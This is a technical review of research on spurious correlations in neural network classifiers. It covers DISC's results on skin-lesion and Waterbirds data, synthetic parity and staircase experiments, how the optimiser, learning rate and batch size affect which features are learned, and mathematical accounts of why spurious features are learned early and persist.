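The score does not identify the feature. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that lesion classifiers may combine several weak correlations into a strong one, but they think the main cause is more likely to be differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. A network could rely on such differences without relying on any concept in the bank.

DISC's 55.1% is harder to interpret. It is a large improvement on ERM, and it exceeds the best competitor (45.5%) by about as much as that competitor exceeds ERM. But the network still ranks the pair wrongly 45% of the time, although its average sensitivity to the three concepts is close to zero. It may recognise melanomas fairly well but still rely on spurious features that cancel much of the benefit, or it may have stopped relying on those features without learning much about the lesions.

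The images contain enough information for a much better score. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything around the lesion with an average background and used ordinary splits, their network scored 81.5%. Some spurious features, such as hair and gel bubbles, lie on top of the lesion and remained in the images, so the lesion alone might give a somewhat lower score. On the trap sets, the same replacement raised one network's score from 44.7% to 62.4%, but a larger network's score only from 52.6% to 55.8%.

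A test from the 2022 study could show which explanation is right for DISC. Bissoto and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on 12,360 images and got an AUROC of 0.58 on strongly biased trap sets. When they enlarged the lesion in the test images and replaced the background with random noise, the same network scored above 0.72. The network had learned to recognise melanomas, but the background had masked this ability, much as with the Waterbirds network tested on plain grey backgrounds. If the DISC network improved as much on such images, it was still relying on the background despite its low sensitivity. Wu and colleagues report no such test, and they did not check whether rulers or ink could still be read from the representation, so it is unknown whether the network retained these features under DISC.

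DISC aims to keep a concept's importance the same across subsets of the data. In slides for a conference talk, Wu and colleagues call this a "necessary condition" of an ideal model. That claim is appropriately limited, because a network can meet the condition and still classify lesions badly.

The best competing method scored 45.5%, which probably understates what other methods could do on this dataset. Several of them require a group label for each image, and Wu and colleagues defined the groups by hair alone, although there are seven spurious features. Group DRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, scored 36.4%, the same as ERM. In the 2022 study, Bissoto and colleagues defined a group for each combination of diagnosis and the seven features that occurs in the data, and Group DRO then reached an AUROC of 0.68, 10 points above ERM.

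### Which parts of DISC produce the gain

Wu and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of DISC. The first kept the sensitivities fixed at values computed from a fully trained ERM network. The second blended in concept pictures at random, without using sensitivity. The third blended nothing and gave less weight to training images that seemed to contain spurious concepts.

| Version | Skin lesions | Waterbirds | MetaShift | FMoW |
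|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DISC | 55.1% | 88.7% | 72.6% | 36.1% |
| Fixed sensitivities | 47.1% | 86.5% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Random concepts | 49.3% | 85.9% | 64.5% | 32.1% |
| Reweighting only | 35.9% | 81.4% | 62.5% | 32.0% |

(The MetaShift figure for full DISC is slightly lower here than in the main comparison.)

On skin lesions, blending in random colours and textures accounts for 12.9 of the 18.7 points that DISC gains over ERM. This may help because almost any added texture weakens the spurious textures the network relies on, or because blending makes the 1,826 images harder to memorise. Choosing concepts by their current sensitivity adds the remaining 5.8 points. This part of the gain best supports using concept sensitivity as a guide to what a network relies on.

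The version with fixed sensitivities did slightly worse than random choice on skin lesions and FMoW. Wu and colleagues found that it removed the correlations for concepts with high sensitivity, but that the correlations for other concepts could become more severe. A network that can no longer use one spurious feature may thus come to rely on another later in training. This is a reason for caution about claims that an intervention has removed spurious features in general when only the targeted ones have been measured.

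The low score may have more mundane explanations. The fixed values come from a finished ERM network, whose errors and representation differ from those of a network early in training, so they may have been a poor guide from the start. Chance could also explain the gap between fixed and random choice on skin lesions, which is only 2.2 points, about the same as the variation between repeated runs of full DISC (a standard deviation of 2.3 points). Wu and colleagues do not report standard deviations for the reduced versions.

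The Waterbirds result has a more serious confounder. Wu and colleagues gave extra weight to the minority group when they trained DISC on this dataset, because its groups are so uneven. This upweighting uses group labels, which DISC does not otherwise need, and directly counteracts the correlation between bird and background. Upweighting alone reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.2% in their comparison, but 88.0%, within a point of DISC, in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The 25-point improvement over ERM is therefore poor evidence that blending in bamboo and forests made the network stop relying on backgrounds.

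Ordinary augmentation, such as random crops and flips, may also contribute. In the example commands published with Wu and colleagues' code, the DISC run on MetaShift turns on an augmentation option and uses half the learning rate of the ERM run. If the other DISC runs also used augmentation, the fairer baselines are in the second column of the main table, 38.9% for skin lesions and 76.4% for Waterbirds.

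### Stand-in concepts

None of the three plotted concepts is one of the seven spurious features. Wu and colleagues match "stripes" with rulers because a ruler's markings look like stripes, and they match gel bubbles and ink in a similar way, presumably with "dotted" and "stained". They treat these concepts as stand-ins for features missing from the concept bank.

The matches are plausible but loose. Rulers have by far the strongest association with the diagnosis, while "dotted" has the highest total sensitivity. The bank also contains "bubbly", which seems a more natural match for gel bubbles, and "blackness", which could represent dark corners, but neither is in the top three.

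A stand-in could also correspond to a core feature. Dermatologists look for irregular dots and streaks inside a lesion when they diagnose melanoma, and a CAV fitted to generated pictures of dots or stripes may also respond to those in the lesion. Blending such pictures into the images would then weaken the evidence the network should use, which might be one reason DISC scores so close to chance.

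Adding rulers to images would test the reliance directly, as planted tags did for Adebayo and colleagues. *S²COPE* (2026) reports a similar experiment with coloured calibration patches, which appear mostly with benign lesions in a larger ISIC collection of 29,967 images. Inserting a patch into images of malignant lesions that the model had classified correctly made it misclassify 74.9% of them. The researchers then used automatically discovered concepts, such as "green circular patch", to filter images with patches out of the training data, and refitted the final classifier on top of a frozen model. The error rate fell only to 59.9%, so most of the reliance remained, perhaps partly because the filter missed about one in six of the images with patches.

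### What the theorem covers

Wu and colleagues also prove that DISC has a lower test error than ERM in a simplified setting, where the model is linear and its inputs are lists of concept values. Core concepts equal the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by a fixed signal, plus noise. Each spurious concept belongs to one class and appears in only some of that class's environments. In the test data, the spurious concepts are pure noise.

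With enough training data, the sensitivities of the core concepts shrink towards zero, while those of the spurious concepts stay above a fixed level. DISC therefore almost always draws spurious concepts, and blending spreads them to the other class. The updates then amount to gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, so the weights converge exponentially fast to a solution that gives the spurious concepts less weight than ERM does. This lowers the test error because the spurious concepts contribute only noise in the test data.

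A single spurious concept shows how this works. Let g be the average amount of the concept in its own class, and c the amount that blending adds to the other class. The formulas in the proof then reduce to:

ERM weight = g / (1 + g²)

DISC weight = (g − c) / (1 + g² + c²)

With g = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the weight on the spurious concept falls from 0.40 to 0.15. It reaches zero only if c equals g, so the theorem guarantees less reliance on the concept but not zero reliance.

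The proof also has a gap. To show that the weight always shrinks, Wu and colleagues treat g as either 0 or 1, but they have already assumed that the concept's presence differs between environments, which puts g between 0 and 1. Blending can then reverse the weight's sign and increase its size. With g = 0.25 and c = 0.9, the ERM weight is 0.24 and the DISC weight is −0.35, so the concept then counts as evidence for the wrong class. Blending at about half strength would normally add well under 0.9, however, so the conclusion probably holds for the settings that Wu and colleagues used.

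A more important limit is that they assume the encoder has already learned every concept. The theorem describes how a last layer weights existing features, so it cannot explain when a network that starts from random weights learns to detect rulers. The representation in this setting also retains the spurious concepts by construction.

### Later work and the starting weights

No later study appears to have repeated or disputed the two sensitivity curves. The closest work, by Schmalwasser and colleagues, tracked textures but measured their presence, not the network's reliance on them. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) provides independent evidence that spurious features are learned early. It uses prediction depth, a measure of how early in a network's layers its answer for an example is settled. On medical and other images, spurious features easier than the core feature appeared early in training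 and hurt performance on new data, while harder ones did no harm. Neither study tested whether the skin-lesion network's reliance persists under ERM, so that finding still rests on one experiment with three repeated runs.

It is also unclear whether the networks started from random or pretrained weights. Wu and colleagues write that the model tends to learn from spurious features early on "with randomly initialized weights", which suggests that the whole network started from scratch. But the phrase could refer to the last layer alone, which starts from random weights even when the encoder is pretrained. Their appendix gives only the architecture, a ResNet-50 for every dataset except FMoW, and the published commands also name the architecture but include no option for the starting weights.

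For Waterbirds, the encoder was almost certainly pretrained. The ERM results in the comparison, 97.0% on average and 63.7% in the worst group, match those of Yao and colleagues, including the standard deviations, as do the results for several other methods. Yao and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50, and two of them co-wrote the DISC study. Results this good would also be surprising from a network trained from random weights.

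There is no comparable clue for skin lesions. Plain networks scored 44.7% and 52.6% on the trap sets of Bissoto and colleagues, well above the 36.4% of Wu and colleagues' ERM network. Random starting weights could explain the ERM network's lower score, because a network with only 1,826 images to learn from might pick up rulers and ink long before it learned anything useful about lesions. Differences in architecture and testing could also explain it. If the encoder was pretrained, it could probably detect dots and stripes before the first epoch, and the curves then show how a network starts to use features it already has, not how it first learns them.

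## Controlled experiments on when spurious and core features are learned

The skin-lesion curves don't show which features the network relied on, or whether its encoder could already detect them before training. Synthetic tasks avoid both problems because the experimenter defines the core and spurious features and can train the network from random weights. Qiu and colleagues built such a task from strings of +1s and −1s, in which they could vary the complexity of the spurious feature without changing how well it predicts the label.

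### Parity and staircase functions

A parity function multiplies a fixed set of entries in the string, and its degree is the number of entries in that set. For example, the parity of (+1, +1, −1) is −1. Flipping any one entry flips the result, so knowing only two of the three entries does not help predict the parity.

A staircase function adds up products of increasing length and returns +1 if the total is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. At degree 3 the total is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. For a string that starts with 1, 1, −1, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the answer is +1, as it would be if the third entry were 1. Guessing from x₁ alone gives the right answer for 75% of all strings. A network can therefore learn a staircase one term at a time, whereas a partial solution to a parity function does no better than chance.

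Some entries in each string determine the core function, others determine the spurious function, and the rest are irrelevant. The label is the value of the core function. The spurious function matches the label in most strings and has the opposite value in a fraction m of them.

Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons, using SGD with a batch size of 64. They generated new strings for every step, so the network could not lower its loss by memorising the minority group.

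They measured reliance on balanced test data, in which the two functions agree on half of the strings. The core correlation is 1 if the network's answers always match the core function and 0 if they are unrelated to it. The spurious correlation is the same measure for the spurious function. If a is the accuracy on strings where the functions agree and b the accuracy where they disagree, the definitions reduce to:

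core correlation = a + b − 1

spurious correlation = a − b

| Network | a | b | Core correlation | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only the spurious function | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Partly relies on it | 100% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Computes the core function | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The spurious correlation is the accuracy gap between majority and minority examples. The decoded correlations measure what the representation contains. To compute them, Qiu and colleagues froze the network after each epoch, fitted a new last layer to one of the two functions on up to 2,000 balanced examples, and tested that layer on other examples. A high decoded spurious correlation therefore indicates that the representation retains the spurious feature.

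### When each feature appears

With a spurious parity of degree 4, a core parity of degree 10 and m = 0.1, the network learned the two features in clearly separate phases. The spurious correlation spiked early, before the network had learned any of the core function, and the core correlation rose later.

The two learning phases overlapped when the functions were instead staircases of degree 7 (spurious) and 14 (core), with the same m. The network learned the low steps of both functions before the high ones.

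A calculation from the definitions suggests why. At m = 0.1, the first entry's correlation with the label is 0.25 for the spurious staircase and 0.21 for the core staircase, so the two features provide signals of similar strength at the start of training. In the parity task, no single entry correlates with the label, so the network has to find four entries together to use the spurious feature and ten to use the core feature, which is far harder.

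Qiu and colleagues think staircases are the better model of real data, because learning the simple parts of a real feature tends to help a network learn the complicated parts. If they are right, the clean sequence that Just Train Twice depends on, in which the network learns the spurious feature first and the core feature later, is a special case that arises when the spurious feature is much easier to learn than the core one.

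A spurious feature also delays learning of the core feature. Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs a network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95, which is an accuracy of 97.5% on balanced data, and repeated the measurement 30 times for most settings. Simpler spurious functions caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core function slowed learning noticeably. The minority share had little effect on training time above about 0.2, but training time rose steeply when the share fell below that.

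Unlimited new data lets the network learn the core function eventually, but with a fixed training set it may never fully do so, because it may fit every example first. On 60,000 fixed strings, with a spurious staircase of degree 10, a core staircase of degree 14 and m = 0.1, the network finished with a core correlation of 0.56, or 78% accuracy on balanced data. The same network trained on balanced data reached 0.76, or 88% accuracy. Learning from a fixed set was even harder for parity functions, where many runs stalled at a low core correlation and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

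### What remains once the core feature is learned

Given enough new strings, the network fitted the core function perfectly even at m = 0.01. Its spurious correlation must then have been zero, since a network that is always right has no accuracy gap between the groups. So in this setting, ordinary training stops the network's answers from depending on the spurious feature, even when that feature is right 99% of the time.

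However, the spurious correlation decoded from the network's representation at m = 0.1 stayed high long after the network had learned the core function, even with a penalty on large weights. The last layer also continued to use the spurious feature. In the trained parity network, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 on neurons devoted to the core feature and 0.97 on neurons devoted to the spurious one. This resembles the toy bird network with w_b = 3 and w_s = 1, which labels every ordinary image correctly although the background still shifts its score.

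At m = 0.4, by contrast, the decoded spurious correlation and the weights on the spurious neurons both fell as the network learned the core function. A network can therefore lose a spurious feature without any intervention, at least when the feature is a weak predictor. The rulers in the skin-lesion images have a minority share of roughly 29%, which is between these two cases.

The spurious feature may survive partly because it occupies its own neurons. Qiu and colleagues tracked the incoming weights of individual neurons and found two groups of neurons. Almost all the neurons that became tuned to the spurious entries early in training remained tuned to them, while the core feature developed in neurons that were not part of the early spike. A four-layer network trained on staircases showed the same separation, with core neurons in one layer receiving input mainly from core neurons in the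 layer below.

The evidence for separate neurons is much weaker for photographs. Qiu and colleagues trained one new last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the spurious feature, then counted the neurons with large weights in each. On Waterbirds they found 135 neurons for the bird, 72 for the background and only 6 in both sets. But the representation of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, and two randomly chosen sets of these sizes would share about 5. The overlaps for two other image datasets, 5 and 12 neurons, are also slightly above the 3 and 10 or so expected by chance. The small overlap shows that a classifier can predict either feature from a few neurons, which would be true even if many other neurons encoded both.

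### Prediction depth and harder spurious features

*Beyond Distribution Shift* uses prediction depth to measure difficulty, because photographs, unlike parity functions, have no degree. At each layer of a trained network, the researchers find the training examples whose activations are most similar to those of a given image and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label no longer changes. The average prediction depth over a dataset indicates how difficult the dataset is for that kind of network.

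The researchers tested whether difficulty determines which feature a network uses by stacking two small pictures in one image, with the core feature at the bottom and the spurious feature at the top. The two features agreed in every training image, so m was zero. They then trained a ResNet-18 and tested it on images with the top half blacked out.

| Core feature (average depth) | Spurious feature (average depth) | Accuracy without the spurious feature |
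|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress (3.9) | Plane or car (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Coat or dress (3.9) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Plane or car (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Plane or car (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | White patch on one class (1.1) | 68.8% |

The networks did almost perfectly without the spurious feature when it was harder than the core feature, but usually did no better than chance without it when it was easier. The white patch is a partial exception, with results that varied widely across the four runs (a standard deviation of 20 points).

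Both halves predicted the label perfectly, so the training data did not favour either. The result therefore isolates the network's bias towards easy features. It does not show whether reliance on those features fades with further training, because there were no minority examples to penalise it.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* claims that only easier spurious features do harm. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers call a spurious feature harmful if breaking its link with the label makes the label harder for the network to predict. The stacked images still test the claim, since the depths in the table come from networks trained on each kind of picture separately. Difficulty also depends on the architecture. A patch whose position indicates the label is easy to learn for a network sensitive to position, but useless to one that ignores where things are in an image.

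The researchers also used this measure to look at a real spurious feature during training. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain to treat it. After one epoch, the distribution of prediction depths had peaks at layers 4 and 40, and heat maps of the image regions that influenced those layers highlighted drains and other artefacts. These two peaks barely changed during the rest of training, while a third peak grew at layer 88 as the network learned the harder images. At the end of training, the AUROC was 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 0.74 when they did not.

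The model seems to learn the spurious feature early, and later training doesn't seem to remove it, which agrees with how Wu and colleagues interpret the skin-lesion curves. But the evidence for the timing is indirect, because only the heat maps connect the early peaks to drains.

### Adam and SGD

All the string experiments above used SGD, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a feature with a weak early signal develops slowly. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Weights with small gradients can then move about as fast as weights with large ones, which ought to help the core feature catch up.

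Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, tested this on the staircase task. The core function had degree 8, the spurious function had degree 1 (a single entry of the string), and m was 0.1. They trained three-layer networks with each optimiser and compared them at the same training loss.

| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Decoded core correlation | 0.51 | 0.87 |
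| Decoded spurious correlation | 0.78 | 0.36 |

A network that used only the spurious entry would score 90% on data with the same correlation, so the SGD network had probably gained little from the core function. The bottom row is more relevant to retention because it shows that Adam left much less of the spurious feature in the representation, at the same minority share at which Qiu and colleagues found that SGD preserved it. These final values do not show whether Adam removed the feature or never learned it as strongly.

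Adam did not solve the problem on images. Vasudeva and colleagues stacked handwritten digits (spurious) on photographs of cars and trucks (core), with m = 0.05. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71.0% and 84.7%, respectively. Training with Adam had produced a better encoder, but before refitting, the outputs still relied overwhelmingly on the digit.

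Another experiment paired each digit with a small coloured patch, then swapped the colours in the test images. The network trained with Adam scored 86%, and the one trained with SGD scored 66.6%. The SGD network's predictions matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which fits the idea that SGD favours simpler solutions.

### Learning rate

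Adam and SGD need different learning rates, so comparing the optimisers also means comparing learning rates. The learning rate alone can have a very large effect. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with SGD until they classified every training example correctly, varying only the learning rate between runs. Accuracy on balanced test data generally rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracies across the learning rates they tried.

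| Data | Network | m | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.1 | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 0.025 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 0.025 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 0.025 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Digits stacked on photographs | ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

(The image tasks have ten classes, so guessing would score 10% on them and 50% on parity.)

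The parity row uses Qiu and colleagues' task, but with a fixed set of 10,000 strings. A network with a low learning rate fitted all of them but scored barely above chance on balanced data, so it must have memorised minority strings. Networks given an endless supply of new strings go on to learn the core function. Whether reliance on the spurious feature fades "with more training" therefore depends on whether that means more data or more passes through the same data.

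Barsbey and colleagues also tested the effect of more training passes directly. After the network had classified every coloured digit in the training set correctly, they continued training until the average loss was below 0.00001. Test accuracy hardly changed at low or high learning rates, so the extra training did not remove whatever reliance on spurious features remained.

Their explanation for the benefit of large steps starts with the early phase, when the network predicts mainly from the spurious feature. Large steps make the network's scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, and very confident mistakes produce a large loss. Suppose m = 0.1 and a network uses only the spurious feature, with a score that favours the matching class by 2. It gives that class a probability of 88%, and the minority examples account for 65% of the total loss. If the score grows to 4, the probability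 is 98% and the minority examples account for 96% of the loss. The next updates then depend almost entirely on the examples that the network misclassifies, much as if they had extra weight.

Several observations fit this account. Across runs, balanced test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the training loss that came from minority examples. Maps of which pixels influenced the answer showed that networks at both learning rates focused on the spurious feature early in training, but only the network with the high rate later stopped doing so. In a ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits at a high rate, almost all the neurons that responded mainly to the digit after about ten steps still did at the end, while those that responded mainly to colour at that point had often stopped doing so.

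That last finding conflicts with the stable spurious neurons in the string experiments. The learning rate may explain the difference, because Qiu and colleagues used a default of 0.0001, one hundredth of the lowest rate that Barsbey and colleagues tried on the parity task. Retention at m = 0.1 may therefore depend on small SGD steps rather than occur in ordinary training generally. Repeating the decoded-correlation measurements at several learning rates would test this directly.

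A large learning rate may be needed only at the start of training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of object photographs, Barsbey and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and later cut it to 0.001. Networks that took 1,000 steps before the cut gained almost the full benefit of the larger rate. CIFAR-10 has no designated spurious feature, so this result concerns accuracy in general.

### Batch size and input noise

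Smaller batches, which make each step noisier, seem to help in a similar way. Barsbey and colleagues kept the learning rate low and varied the batch size, apparently from 100 images down to 3. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 on coloured digits ranged from 68.4% to 90.3%.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, studied batch size on a two-class version of the task. The networks had to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour matched the class in 90% of the training images, so m was 0.1. The networks learned colour quickly and the digit later. Colour accounted for more of the variation in the raw pixels, 25.4% against 16.6% for the digit class, which may be why the networks learned it first.

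Smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. Random noise added to the pixels increased it, although the noise carried no information about the class. Li and colleagues suggest that a network can use colour for most images and memorise the exceptions by their individual noise patterns, without learning the digits. Noise probably also hides a digit's shape more than its colour, because the network can average colour over many pixels.

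One experiment compared a network trained on the full dataset at every step with one trained in batches of 128 images. Both networks classified every training image correctly. The gradient of a network's output for each image indicates how that image would change the weights. These gradients separated the images by colour after full-batch training and by digit after small-batch training.

The accuracy figures are less decisive. On test images with the same correlation as the training set, the full-batch network scored 97.10% and the small-batch network 98.06%. Even if all the errors were on minority images, the networks classified 71% and 81% of those correctly, so both relied on colour only to a limited extent. But on minority images, the small-batch network could have been up to 29 points better than the full-batch network, or somewhat worse.

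Li and colleagues explain the effect of batch size with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, pushing the weights towards the core feature or towards the spurious one. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss after the update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and players occasionally switch strategies at random.

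An example gains most when the update favours the same feature as its own strategy, so each strategy does best when it is common. In full-batch training, every example faces the same population, so an early majority for the spurious feature sustains itself. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with very rare random switches between strategies, the whole population ends up with the spurious strategy. In small random batches, a few examples with the core strategy are sometimes grouped together and do well, so that strategy can spread. In the corresponding theorem for small batches, the whole population ends up with the core strategy.

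These results depend on strong assumptions. The network must already contain separate parts for the two features, and the two strategies must be at right angles to each other and equally strong. The loss is a squared error, unlike the logarithmic loss in most of the experiments. The all-or-nothing outcomes are also hard to reconcile with two trained networks that both recognised most minority digits. Li and colleagues note that early learning of the spurious feature can become very difficult to reverse, and they add equations for how strongly training has developed each part of the network. In simulations that started the spurious part at 0.4 and the core part at 0.02, the core part overtook the spurious part when data noise was low but never when it was high.

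### From strings to photographs and text

In all these experiments, a network that starts from random weights learns the spurious feature first if that feature is clearly easier to learn. The results later in training differ because the experiments use different minority shares, amounts of data and step sizes, each of which can change the outcome. A claim that ERM removes or retains a spurious feature is incomplete without these three conditions.

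In the string tasks, the core and spurious features use separate entries, and the core function predicts every label perfectly. Qiu and colleagues point out that neither holds for common text datasets. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "not". Deleting a "not" removes the spurious feature but also changes the sentence's meaning. People also disagree about some of the labels. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks on MultiNLI and on a set of online comments, the learning curves followed no single pattern that they could explain.

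On stacked images, networks that started with ImageNet weights, unlike those that started with random weights, kept a low spurious correlation throughout training, even when the minority share was small or the spurious feature was very simple. A pretrained network can use the core feature from the start, so the prominent early spurious phase in the string experiments may be short or absent during fine-tuning.

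## Mathematical accounts of which feature is learned first and whether it fades

In the string experiments, the spurious feature was often learned first, delayed learning of the core feature, and stayed in the representation afterwards. Mathematical analyses of small networks give a reason for each effect and show how it depends on the minority share. The analyses cover only networks with one or two layers, and some of their steps are unproved assumptions taken from experiments.

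### The head start

Qiu and colleagues calculated the gradient that each incoming weight of a neuron receives before the first training step. For parity functions, a weight on a relevant entry gets a different gradient from a weight on an irrelevant one. The size of this gap indicates how strongly training favours a feature at the start. Let s be the degree of the spurious parity and c the degree of the core parity. For a neuron whose incoming weights all start at 1, the gaps are, apart from their signs:

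spurious gap = (½ − m) × (ξ(s − 1) − ξ(s + 1))

core gap = ½ × (ξ(c − 1) − ξ(c + 1))

Here ξ(k) is the correlation between the parity of k entries and the majority vote of the whole string. The vote matters because a neuron with equal weights switches on when the +1s outnumber the −1s. In a string of n entries, ξ(k) shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so each entry added to a parity weakens its signal by a factor of about √n.

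With degrees 4 and 10 and m = 0.1, the spurious gap is about 16 times the core gap for strings of 21 entries, and about 6,000 times for strings of 101. Because of the factor ½ − m, the spurious gap falls to zero when m reaches ½, where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

This lemma describes only the starting point. Qiu and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show how the gap leads to a learned feature, but that proof divides training into artificial stages. The first layer trains for one gradient step, its small weights are deleted, and then only the last layer trains. They therefore do not prove that ordinary SGD learns the spurious parity first.

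Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyze the start of ordinary gradient descent in a two-layer network with squared-error loss. Each input is the sum of a core vector, a spurious vector at right angles to it, and random noise. Early in training, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and Yang and colleagues prove that each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to time during this phase. The spurious feature's contribution is also proportional to how much more often that feature occurs in one class than in the other.

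If the classes are equally large and have the same minority share, the theorem reduces to a simple ratio:

spurious contribution / core contribution = (1 − 2m) × (length of spurious vector)² / (length of core vector)²

If the vectors are equally long and m = 0.05, the spurious feature contributes 90% as much as the core feature. To contribute more, its vector's squared length must be at least 1.11 times the core vector's. A background that fills most of a photograph probably meets this condition easily.

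A second theorem applies slightly later, when the near-linear model has converged. Its bound depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, which is how much the feature varies between examples relative to its length. If the spurious feature's ratio is one tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output for a majority example, where the labels are +1 and −1. The theorem requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

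*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar early advantage for the spurious feature in very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Both proofs therefore apply to a stage when the network has barely begun to learn features.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the spurious contribution lasts throughout training, because it brings the loss on most majority examples close to zero. They do not prove that it lasts, but they report an example. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs. The network learned to associate green leaves with insects in the first few epochs, and heat maps showed that it was still using the leaves at the end of training.

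### The slow-down

Suppose a network has learned the spurious feature and nothing else. Its score is z when the feature points to the label +1 and −z when it points to −1. The logistic function, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a probability. Since the feature is right for a fraction 1 − m of the examples, the average loss is:

−(1 − m) log φ(z) − m log φ(−z)

The loss is lowest when φ(z) = 1 − m, which gives z = log((1 − m)/m). At m = 0.05, the best score is 2.94, and the network assigns 95% probability to the label that the spurious feature indicates.

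This confidence weakens the signal for learning the core feature. Each example contributes to the gradient for the core weights in proportion to the network's error on it, which is one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The table shows these errors at m = 0.05.

| | Untrained network | After fitting the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each majority example | 0.5 | 0.05 |
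| Error on each minority example | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Majority contribution (95% of examples) | 0.475 | 0.0475 |
| Minority contribution (5% of examples) | 0.025 | 0.0475 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.095 |

The total falls to 0.095/0.5 = 0.19 of its original value. For any minority share m, each of the two groups contributes m(1 − m), so the total is 2m(1 − m). Dividing this by the original total of ½ gives the factor 4m(1 − m) in Qiu and colleagues' lemma.

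The two groups' gradients on the spurious weight now cancel, so it stops growing. Their gradients on the core weights point in the same direction, so the core feature keeps growing, but more slowly. Its growth rate is multiplied by 0.04 when the minority share m is 0.01, by 0.36 at m = 0.1, by 0.64 at m = 0.2 and by 0.96 at m = 0.4. This fits the steep rise in training time at small minority shares in the string experiments.

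*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes the same stage more optimistically. Once the network has fully exploited the spurious feature, the majority examples produce less signal, so the minority examples gain relative weight, which may be enough for a capable network to learn the core feature. The table supports the claim about relative weight, since the minority's share of the core gradient rises from 5% to 50%. But the total gradient falls by four fifths, so in this simple model the imbalance also slows learning.

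The factor of 0.19 depends on Qiu and colleagues' assumption that the network consists of one part that has fitted the spurious feature perfectly and another whose output is still close to zero. They observed separate groups of neurons in their experiments but did not prove that training produces them.

### Why the spurious weight survives

Now suppose the core part of the network has begun to work and adds k to the score for the correct label. The spurious part adds z for majority examples and subtracts z for minority examples. The average loss becomes:

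−(1 − m) log φ(k + z) − m log φ(k − z)

The table below gives the value of z that minimizes this loss for each k, with m = 0.05. The last column shows the strength of the core feature's gradient relative to training on balanced data at the same k.

| Core score k | Best spurious score z | Relative core gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.43 |
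| No limit | 1.47 | 0.44 |

The best spurious score stays positive because the spurious feature still carries information. While the network is not fully confident in the core feature, a small positive spurious score reduces the total loss on 95% of the examples by more than it increases the loss on the other 5%. Qiu and colleagues found that the slow-down also becomes milder as the core feature develops.

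When k is large, the loss is close to e^(−k) × ((1 − m)e^(−z) + m·e^z), which is smallest at z = ½ log((1 − m)/m), whatever the value of k. The best spurious score therefore falls to half its original value and no further. They write that it would fall to zero if k could grow without limit, but this appears to be a mistake. The correction makes the case for persistence stronger than they claim, although the spurious feature's share of the total score does shrink towards zero.

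At m = 0.05, the core score overtakes the best spurious score at about 1.81. From then on, the network labels every minority example correctly, although its confidence still depends on the spurious feature. A weak spurious feature has less lasting influence. At m = 0.4, the best spurious score falls from 0.41 to 0.20, and on balanced data it is zero at every stage.

The spurious feature's share of the score also falls very slowly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that the gradients of logistic-type losses shrink as the network fits the data. Later gradients may eventually remove a spurious component that the network learned early, but this takes exponentially long. For example, if a quantity k grows at a rate proportional to e^(−k), going from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as going from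 0 to 5.

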